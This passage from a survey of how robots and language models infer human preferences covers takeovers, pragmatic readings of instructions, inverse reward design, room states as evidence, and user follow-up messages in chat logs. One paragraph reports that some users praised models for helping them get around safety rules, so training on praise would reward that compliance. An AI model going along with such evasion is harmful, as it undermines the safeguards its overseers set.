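When a person takes the controls, the robot gets both a warning and a demonstration of what to do next. Many methods use only part of this information. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık objects to treating every takeover as the same penalty, or as just another demonstration, because the timing of a takeover shows how much risk the person will accept.

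Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision itself. The person has an action *a* in mind and has to decide before seeing what the robot does next, so they rely on a prediction of its behaviour, written $\hat\pi$. The probability that they take over is

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a) = F\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

Here *c* is the effort of stepping in, and *F* is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The person tends to take over when their own action seems better than the robot's expected one by more than *c*.

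Suppose the robot is reaching past a jar. A careful reach is worth 3 points. Knocking the jar over loses 4 points if the owner minds a lot, or 1 point if the owner minds only a little. Let *c* be 1.

| Owner's prediction | Takes over if the loss is 4 | Takes over if the loss is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that the robot hits the jar | 84% | 31% |
| 10% chance that the robot hits the jar | 27% | 18% |

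For the wary owner in the first row, a takeover multiplies the odds that they mind a lot by 2.7. Letting the robot continue divides those odds by 4.4, so it is the stronger evidence for this owner. The trusting owner in the second row would probably let the robot continue whether or not they minded a lot, so doing so hardly changes the odds.

The robot can't observe the prediction, so Korkmaz and Bıyık train one neural network to estimate it and another to estimate how the person would act. They assume the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means differences in *Q* equal differences in the log probabilities of the person's actions, so they can write the whole formula without *Q*. The result is a policy rather than a reward function, so it may not carry over to a changed environment.

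They tested the method on a real robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The arm started with a policy that couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while three other methods that learn from takeovers improved little. In a separate study, ten people supervised the same task and took over about 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. The study of real people supports the model more directly than the simulations do, because the simulated people followed the model by design.

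The model accounts only for the current situation, but people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. It also assumes people predict the robot's behaviour accurately. Participants watched three of the robot's attempts before they started, but an owner with a new robot may be much too wary or too trusting. The researchers also had to set *c* and the noise level separately for each task, much as others have to choose β.

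Bıyık treats the absence of a takeover as implicit approval only when the person is present and able to intervene. If the owner has gone to answer the door, the robot learns nothing about the jar from the lack of a takeover.

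## Language and written objectives

Pushing a robot's arm or pressing stop only works while the robot is moving. With language, the owner can say what they care about before the task starts. But the robot still has to work out which behaviours fit an instruction like "avoid the rug", and what it can learn from the owner's choice of those words over others.

### Literal and pragmatic readings

A *literal* reader treats every behaviour that fits the words as equally good. If an owner tells a robot to "avoid the rug", a literal reader has no reason to rule out standing in the doorway all day. A *pragmatic* reader also considers what else the speaker could have said. An owner who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said "stay put".

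The earlier example with two possible rug penalties shows how this works. The route round the rug is worth −6 and standing still is worth −7. Crossing the rug is worth −8 if the owner minds it (*w* = 2) and −4 if not (*w* = 0). The owner can say one of three things, and each is worth the average reward of the behaviours it allows. "Avoid the rug" allows going round or standing still, and "go any way you like" allows all three behaviours. With β = 2 and equal starting beliefs, the general choice formula gives:

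| Sentence | Value if *w* = 2 | Value if *w* = 0 | Likelihood if *w* = 2 | Likelihood if *w* = 0 | Belief that *w* = 2 after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the rug" | −6.5 | −6.5 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| "Stay put" | −7 | −7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| "Go any way you like" | −7 | −5.67 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

"Stay put" raises the belief in *w* = 2 exactly as much as "avoid the rug", although it doesn't mention the rug. Neither sentence's value depends on *w*, so all the evidence comes from the owner not saying "go any way you like", which someone who didn't mind the rug would usually have preferred.

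The same reasoning applies to the robot in the doorway. Another owner might also mind the rug but want the robot to wait, so that standing still is worth −1. This owner would nearly always say "stay put" and would say "avoid the rug" less than 1% of the time. Hearing "avoid the rug" therefore favours, by about 86 to one, the owner who wants the groceries delivered.

As with other implicit choice sets, the result depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. If the owner could also have said "take the long way round", the belief that the owner minds the rug is 0.68 after "avoid the rug", instead of 0.79. An owner who minds the rug would often have chosen the added sentence, because it describes the best route exactly.

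### Rational speech acts

Cognitive scientists had already modelled pragmatic reading in this way. Their *rational speech acts* model has three steps, which Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set out before adapting them to rewards. A literal listener rules out every state of the world in which the sentence would be false. A speaker chooses sentences by the Boltzmann rule, according to how well they would inform that literal listener. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the sentence to what the speaker knew:

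$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid m) \propto e^{\beta\, U(u,m)}, \qquad P_{\text{listener}}(m \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here *u* is the sentence, *m* is the state of the world, and *U* is how useful the sentence is, usually measured as the log of the probability that the literal listener would give to *m*.

The standard example is someone who says "I ate some of the cookies". If there were three cookies and she ate at least one, the sentence is true whether she ate one, two or three, so a literal listener puts the chance that she ate them all at one third. But if she had eaten them all, "I ate all of the cookies" would have been more informative. With β = 1, she would have said "some" only a quarter of the time in that case, so the pragmatic listener lowers the chance to 11%.

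Jeon and colleagues describe their treatment of language as equivalent to the rational speech acts model. The structure is the same, but the speakers usually have different goals. In most rational speech acts models, the speaker tries to inform the listener, while in the rug example the owner chooses the sentence that leads to the best behaviour. These goals can conflict, because a false or exaggerated sentence sometimes leads to better behaviour than a true one.

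### Instructions and descriptions

"Take the spotted green mushroom" is an *instruction*, since it names an action. "Green mushrooms are good" is a *description*, since it gives part of the reward function. Sumers and colleagues asked when a helpful speaker would use each. Their setting has nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns. Green adds two points, blue subtracts two, spots add one, stripes subtract one, and the remaining colour and pattern have no effect. The listener visits a series of patches, each with three kinds of mushroom, and picks one kind in each. The speaker sees only the first patch. If a patch doesn't have the mushroom named in an instruction, a literal listener picks at random.

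Say the first patch has a spotted green mushroom, a plain green one and a striped blue one. Under their model, these are the listener's average points per patch:

| Patches the listener will visit | "Take the spotted green one" | "Green is worth two points" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.58 |

The instruction leads the listener to the best mushroom in the first patch but doesn't help in the two thirds of later patches that lack that mushroom. The description does slightly worse at first because it doesn't distinguish the two green mushrooms, but it stays useful in later patches. Describing is therefore more useful the more the listener will have to do alone.

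Sumers and colleagues then had 99 people act as foraging guides for 28 tourists each, which produced 2,772 pieces of advice. The guides knew whether each tourist would visit one, two or four patches, and chose instructions or descriptions from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more, as the model predicts.

A pragmatic listener can use this habit to infer how far ahead the speaker was thinking. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking mostly about the current patch, so the listener should generalise from it cautiously. In later patches, a literal listener gained an average of 0.79 points from the guides' advice, and a pragmatic listener that made this inference gained 0.94. Listeners that assumed a fixed number of patches gained 0.83 and 0.91. The maximum possible gain was 1.75.

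Under the model, a speaker who cares only about the listener's points should sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth two points when they are worth one. The guides differed from the model in this one respect, regularly choosing the weaker but true description. This helps a robot, which can draw stronger conclusions from speakers who tell the truth.

### Free text about flights

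People who type freely often mix instructions and descriptions in one sentence. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a flight-booking game. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" picks out one flight, which may also be the most expensive one on offer. The wording suggests that the airline mattered more than the price, but an observer who looks only at the chosen flight might conclude that the person likes expensive flights.

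They model the speaker as a mixture:

$$P(u \mid r) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid r) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid r)$$

The first part is the probability that the speaker would use the sentence to pick out the best flight on offer. The second is the probability that the speaker would use it to describe the reward function in general. The weight α sets how much the speaker cares about the current booking compared with later ones.

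Lin and colleagues paired online workers as customer and assistant. Each customer received eight weights, hidden from the assistant, for features such as price, airline and number of stops. In each round, both players saw three flights. After the customer's opening message, the assistant could guess the best flight or ask for another message, and both players did better if the assistant guessed correctly without asking. They then tested whether a model given the 2,568 messages from these games could pick the customer's best flight from new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

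| What the model used | Correct on new sets of flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight each message seemed to pick out | 52.8% |
| Only what the words implied about the weights | 57.8% |
| Both, with α = 0.5 | 59.1% |

Most of the useful information was therefore in the words, and the flight added little. A program that knew three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would have scored 60.2%. The value of each source changed as the game went on, because customers kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, while each new choice of flight revealed something about all eight features. Part of the error came from misreading the messages, since the program that matched messages to flights picked the right flight only 74% of the time.

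The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary customers' preferences may be harder to infer. Choosing the better of the two sources in hindsight for every round would have raised the score to 62.9%. This shows how hard it is to tell whether someone who asks for the cheap JetBlue flight likes JetBlue or is only naming the airline to identify the flight.

### An instruction and an action together

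In Lin's game, the program had to guess the action from the words. Often a machine can also observe what the speaker is doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys. If the person is walking towards a yellow gem, the assistant can work out which key would help.

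In one model, a person has a goal, makes a plan for both themselves and the assistant, and follows their own part of it approximately rationally. The person may also mention a few of the planned steps. A language model supplies the probability of the person's exact words given those steps. The assistant multiplies the probabilities of the actions and the words under each possible goal, then acts to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal.

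Zhi-Xuan and colleagues update only on the person's behaviour when inferring the goal. If the assistant has stood still so far and treats its own stillness as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person has a goal that needs no help.

They tested the method on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, so the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal.

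| What the assistant used | Key puzzles | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 74% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |

A hundred people who judged the key puzzles gave the true goal an average probability of 67%. In the same puzzles, 97% of the keys and doors the combined method chose were the right ones to help with, compared with 65% or less for programs that took the instruction literally.

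The gain from combining words and actions is much larger here than in the flight game, partly because the researchers designed the problems so that context would matter. The method has to check every possible goal in turn, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this becomes unworkable when there are too many. It doesn't ask questions, even when its inference is uncertain.

### Language models as the grounding

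Jeon and colleagues regard working out which trajectories fit a sentence as a key difficulty. Recent work often uses a large language model for this, though projects differ in which parts of the inference they use it for.

*Where and What* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the customer in shopping-style recommendations. It compares how likely the customer's words would be if they liked an item and if they disliked it, and uses the ratio as evidence of whether they like it. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use a language model to generate possible goals for a robot that helps a person cook without being given a list of recipes. After each step, the model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done, scores them, and drops those that no longer fit.

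In 967 simulated cooking sessions, this method took 4.9 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 11 to 13 for methods that used only words or only actions. But its first guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the 56.7% of an earlier method that used dialogue alone. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 79% when the robot could ask questions, about two per session. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. The researchers also tried the system with three people from their lab. One asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie, and the robot began blending before fetching all the ingredients.

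A language model can also pick out which features matter and leave their weights to be learned from demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues for this division because words are good at naming features, but demonstrations are better at showing how to weigh them. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Masked IRL*. In their task, a robot arm carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. A language model reads an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" and marks the numbers that matter. Training penalises the reward network if changing any of the other numbers changes its output.

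On average, a network trained without the marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. The marks contained errors, though:

| Instruction | Marked numbers that really mattered | Numbers that mattered and got a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague, such as "stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

To clarify a vague instruction, the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and guessed what the person was avoiding or approaching. It was right 76.4% of the time. Clarification removed many irrelevant marks but also a few relevant ones, presumably when the model guessed the wrong object. Such errors do less harm with a penalty than with deletion of the unmarked numbers, which worked badly with the language model's marks. Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification,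 so typical results could be somewhat worse. Stronger models than the ones they used, GPT-4o and GPT-5, are now available and may make fewer errors.

Even a good model can go wrong when the instruction is faulty. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) criticises many robot planners for assuming that an instruction makes sense and that the things it mentions exist. Its method checks for ambiguity, hallucination and conflict before planning starts. For example, an instruction to avoid "the rug" is ambiguous if the hall has two. If the hall has none, the language model may hallucinate one by treating a doormat as a rug. An instruction to stay off the rug and put the bag on it contains a conflict.

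It is less clear how well language models handle pragmatic reading by themselves. *PragReST* (2026) says that they still struggle with it, but the studies it cites are from 2023 to 2025. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, and cites work from 2026 in which models that interpret words and images together were poor at judging when to ask for clarification.

Language models can also have difficulty updating beliefs over many observations. In one test from *BayesBench* (2026), models were given 50 film ratings from one person and had to identify which of four types of viewer that person was. Their stated beliefs didn't reliably follow the correct Bayesian answer. This supports the approach of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who use the language model only to get the probability of a sentence and do the updating in ordinary code.

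People can also check the inferences themselves. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a person chooses between two options and then reads, in plain words, what the system would infer from that choice. The person can confirm, remove or change each inference, and the system uses these edits when it fits the weights. This could catch the mistake about expensive flights in the JetBlue example, if people read the inferences carefully.

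### A written reward function as evidence

Some projects skip the inference and have a language model produce the reward directly. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, gave GPT-3 a description or a few examples of the desired behaviour and used its judgements as the reward during training. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper, proposes having language models turn descriptions into reward code. This saves the user from writing formulas, but the code is still a written objective and can leave out something nobody thought to mention.

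Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating such a formula, which they call a *proxy reward*, as evidence about what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her formula on maps with grass and dirt. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered and her formula doesn't penalise, so if it follows the formula literally it may drive straight through.

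Their central assumption is that a designer tends to write formulas that lead to good behaviour *in the environments she had in mind*:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\tilde r, \tilde M)}\big[r(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the formula she wrote, *r* is a candidate for what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The term $\pi(\tilde r, \tilde M)$ is what a robot pursuing the written formula would do there, and β is how good she is at writing formulas. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about *r*. In the language of speech acts, Alice is the speaker, her formula is the sentence, and a robot that simply maximises it is the literal listener. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) draw the same connection starting from language in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, where they treat ordinary speech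 as a way of designing rewards.

Suppose that on Alice's map the dirt path is two points better than a shortcut over the grass if she minds the robot crossing the grass, and one point worse if she doesn't. She can write a formula that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass. With β = 1, she writes the dirt formula with probability 88% if she minds and 27% if she doesn't. Seeing the dirt formula raises the robot's belief that she minds from 50% to 77%.

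The map has no lava, so a formula that penalises lava, one that rewards it and one that doesn't mention it would all produce the same behaviour there. All three formulas are therefore equally likely whatever Alice thinks of lava. The robot's belief about lava doesn't change, and the robot can tell that it knows something about grass and nothing about lava.

Calculating these beliefs takes a lot of computation, because the denominator covers every formula Alice might have written and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples a limited number of formulas. The other works out how a robot would behave on the training map under Alice's formula, then runs ordinary IRL as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

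### What caution costs

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still enter it. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward will cross it whenever that saves time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a set of reward functions from its belief and scores each step with whichever function gives it the lowest value. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes round it.

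They tested this in simulated grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. In the simpler versions, the robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of ground and reliably avoided it. It also handled a version with two sensors whose readings matched during training but differed on lava, which registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Since Alice's formula could have relied on either sensor, the robot went to the target that both identified.

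In the harder versions, nothing in the robot's data identified lava directly. The method still helped when the reward depended on the raw sensor readings. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The designers in these tests were all simulated, so the results don't show how people's formulas go wrong.

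This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If a pot of gold appears on the test map, the robot keeps away from it as it would from lava, because the formula contains as little information about gold as about lava. A household robot that avoids everything new may be safe but of little use in a house where the furniture often changes.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a different constant to each candidate reward function doesn't change which plan has the highest average reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. One option is to set the value of the starting position to zero under every candidate, so that the robot stays put when it is very unsure. In a preliminary comparison, setting the value of the average behaviour on the training map to zero worked better. This makes the robot fall back on what it would have done on that map. The researchers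 suspect that this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

Later methods reduce this drawback in different ways. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate formula for each of several environments and treats each formula as evidence about the same goal. The designer no longer has to find one formula that works everywhere, and lava is no longer unknown once one of the environments contains it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible formulas, those sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer about unclear cases would be essential.

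All of this depends on the robot knowing which environments the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says its method takes as known, among other things, the formulas she could have written and how the robot would act on them, and it describes the training environment as fixed. If Alice considered lava but left it out because the robot is heatproof, a robot that believes she considered only grass and dirt will take long, unnecessary detours.

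## Evidence people leave without meaning to

People also leave evidence of what they want without meaning to. A vase still standing in a busy hall suggests that someone has been walking round it, and a user who copies a chatbot's answer into a document probably found it useful. This evidence takes no extra effort from the person, and companies with many users have a great deal of it. But people don't intend it as a message, as they do when they give a robot an instruction or write its reward function, so the observer has to work out how it came about.

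### The state of a room

Before a robot arrives in a place, the people living there have usually arranged it to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this arrangement to infer preferences that people forget to state. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase on the way. Since the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, she probably took care not to break it.

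The robot sees only the present state, $s_0$, and not what Alice did. It therefore adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in that state:

$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \sum_{\xi \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\xi \mid r)$$

Each past ξ is a trajectory of *T* steps. Its probability combines the Boltzmann model of Alice's actions with the chance that each action would have the effect it did. Shah and colleagues then search for the reward function that best explains the state.

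For example, suppose a vase stands on the straight route through the hall, which is four metres long. The routes to the left and right of the vase are five metres each. The owner loses a point per metre, and either loses two more if the vase breaks or doesn't mind. With β = 1, an owner who minds goes left with probability 0.42 and right with probability 0.42. The vase survives either way, so the robot adds the two and gets 0.84. For an owner who doesn't mind, the sum is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. If each trip is a separate choice and the robot starts with equal beliefs, the result depends heavily on how often the owner has been through the hall:

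| Trips before the robot came | Vase intact if the owner minds | Vase intact if the owner doesn't | Belief that the owner minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 43% | 1.4% | 97% |

Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, one of them in two versions. In most of them, the robot's stated reward left out something Alice cared about. The robot added the inferred reward to the stated one, with a weight the researchers tuned. They compared this robot with one that used only the stated reward and two that each followed a general rule for avoiding side effects. One rule penalised any change to the room, and the other penalised changes that put other situations out of reach.

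| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for closing off situations | Reward inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, stated | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
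| Train needs a battery, not stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the robot that penalised any change broke the train at once to stop it from moving. In the fifth test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, which fits the evidence almost as well, but the mistake did no harm in this test.

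The last test shows a limit. The robot knew where Alice had started, and no sensible route from there went near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence about what she wanted. The robot behaved better when it didn't know where she had started, because it then considered routes that would have passed the vase, and so avoided breaking it.

The method also needs a model of the surroundings. The robot can't infer that Alice put the apples in the basket unless it knows that they don't get there on their own. Shah and colleagues supplied this model, and the list of features, by hand. The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes she has had 100 steps to pick two apples, it will conclude that she hardly wants any. Some preferences leave no trace of this kind, such as the preference for oxygen in the air, which people didn't put there.

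### Simulating the past

Adding up every possible past works only when the world is small enough to list them all. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample likely pasts instead. They train one neural network to guess which action led to a given state, and another to guess the state before that action. They alternate between the two networks to simulate a few steps backwards from the observed state, then simulate forwards from there with a policy that follows the current guess at the reward.

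If the robot's guess about what the owner wants is right, the two simulations should look alike. Suppose the robot sees an intact vase but currently believes the owner wants it broken. The vase stays intact throughout the backward simulation but breaks in the forward one. The update raises the reward for features that are more common in the backward simulation, so it lowers the reward for a broken vase.

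Lindner and colleagues tried this on simulated robots, using states from policies trained on the true reward. For comparison, they also tried a simpler method that rewarded the robot for keeping its features close to those of the observed state, without simulating any past. The table gives the average scores when each method was given a single state.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Simulating the past | Staying close to the observed state |
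|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

The simpler method did better at running, probably because the state includes the speed of each joint, so a snapshot of a running robot already shows most of what running involves. Simulating the past worked better for less obvious skills. From one state, it learned to balance the running robot on its front leg, though the robot sometimes fell over. The simpler method produced nothing similar. The researchers judged this by watching videos.

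The backward networks were hard to train and their errors built up, so the simulations of the balancing skill covered at most ten steps, whereas a room shows the effects of months of someone's life. A room may also be untidy because its owner is too busy to clean it, as Lindner and colleagues point out, and most homes and offices reflect compromises among several people. Neither paper tested the idea on a real room.

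### What users do with an answer

Users of deployed software leave a much fuller record, because the log usually shows both what the system did and how the user reacted. Developers turn these reactions into training signals by assuming a usual meaning for each:

| What the user does | Usual reading | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a draft | The edited version is better | The user fixed the worst part and put up with the rest |
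| Rewords the request | The answer missed the point | The first request was unclear |
| Complains or corrects | The answer was wrong in that respect | The user has thought of a new requirement |
| Accepts a suggestion | It was good | It was quicker to accept and repair |
| Moves on without comment | The answer was fine | The user has stopped trying to get a better one |
| Leaves | The user has what they need | The user has given up |

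An edit is the most informative of these because it shows what the user wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes several ways to use edits. A developer can treat the edited text as a demonstration and train the model to produce it. It is safer to assume only that the edited text is at least as good as the draft, and to treat the pair as an ordinary comparison. This assumption holds even when users stop editing early. Suppose a draft is worth 3 points, correcting one sentence raises it to 4 and takes half a point of effort, and rewriting it raises it to 5 but takes 2 points of effort. The user will correct the sentence and stop. The comparison is still right, but a model trained to copy the edited text will learn to write 4-point texts.

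In chat, most of the evidence is in the user's next message. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores that message with a short list of words. "Incorrect" or "redo" counts as −1, and "thanks" or "continue" as up to +1. The score shrinks when the new message has little to do with the old one, since a change of subject is weaker evidence about the last answer. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind most such methods, that users who step in are on average trying to get a response they will like better. It also lists exceptions. The model may misunderstand the feedback, the message may simply be the next step of the task, or the user's goal may have changed.

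To measure how common this evidence is, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classed 26.5% of the messages as new attempts at an earlier request, with some feedback, 4.8% as plain repeats and only 1.25% as praise. The rest were first requests or new ones.

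Sorting messages is error-prone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Newer models would probably do better, but any misreading still enters the training data as if it were what the user meant.

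### Whether follow-up messages improve a model

Jin and colleagues used the feedback to rewrite the answers it referred to. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce answers more like the rewrites than the originals, given a summary of the user's earlier conversations. The training data came from 1,268 users. Ten people compared the trained model with the untrained one and preferred the trained one 72.6% of the time.

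Training on better answers would help even without the feedback, so that comparison doesn't isolate the feedback's effect. A control model was therefore trained on answers that the same model had rewritten from scratch, without seeing the feedback. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well a model follows instructions, the untrained model won 20.9% of its comparisons, the control 34.7% and the model trained with feedback 35.2%. On new requests from WildChat users, where a language model judged how the individual user would rate each answer, the control won 46.3% and the feedback model 52.0%. So the feedback mainly helped the model suit the people who gave it.

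It also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues used a separate reward model to discard poor data, including rewrites that scored below the original. Without this step, the improvement on WildChat requests fell from 23.4 percentage points to 2.5. Much of the gain therefore depends on a reward model that can already distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent.

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results from a similar comparison. They asked GPT-4o-mini to redo answers that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the complaint. They then trained two smaller models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. The table gives the models' scores after training on WildChat data.

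| Model | MT-Bench, without complaints | MT-Bench, with complaints | WildBench, without complaints | WildBench, with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the test, and hurt on WildBench, which has longer requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already say what they want, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users leave unsaid. If one user asks for a plot and then for a label on its axis, a model trained on the improved answer may start adding things that other users never asked for.

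Praise was no safer to learn from than complaint. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for going along with their attempts to get around its safety rules. A model trained to repeat whatever users praised would learn to go along with such attempts more often.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the tests are partly at fault. They asked models to improve 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback, and checked whether the new answers fixed the problem the user had raised. Feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, they asked a strong language model which answer was better. It picked the corrected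 answer only 34% of the time for the large model's answers and 54% for the small model's.

This is a good reason to distrust tests in which a language model compares two answers, but the evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks. A language model with access to the feedback judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed with a person's only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On answers with planted errors, agreement was much higher, at 0.81, and feedback still raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. The study also didn't train any models. It shows that feedback helps repair the answer it refers to, but feedback could still be a poor guide to other people's requests. Before the experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove feedback that wouldn't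 apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left only 48% of the feedback.

### Learning from the next message directly

The methods so far first decide what a message means and then build a training example from it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the first step. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely it would have been to give its original answer. Each word or word fragment of that answer gets the score

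$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is the fragment, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it, and *o* is the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the model's probability of continuing past "yes" is 40% without the complaint and 5% with it, the continuation scores log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1. Training then makes such continuations less likely. A message on an unrelated subject should hardly change the probabilities, so it should have little effect.

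After four models were trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-up messages, most of their scores rose a little. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 14.0% to 15.5% on a set of hard technical questions. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on the hard questions.

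The method changes the policy without producing a reward function that anyone could inspect. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it amounts to maximising the user's hidden reward, but only under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets them. The method relies on the model's reading of the user's message instead of a separate model of human behaviour. If the model mistakes sarcasm for praise, training will reinforce the wrong answer.

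### Silence, acceptance and giving up

Most answers draw no reaction at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study what a developer can learn when the log shows only whether the user copied an answer. They assume that a user copies it when two things are true: they like it, and they are in a situation where they would copy an answer they liked. If these have probabilities *p* and *q*, and are independent, then

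$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Suppose users like 70% of answers and never copy one they dislike. When they are collecting facts for a document, they copy 80% of the answers they like, so an answer they didn't copy has a 32% chance of being one they liked. When they are chatting, they copy only 5% of the answers they like, and the chance is 69%. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as a failure would train the model to be worse at conversation.

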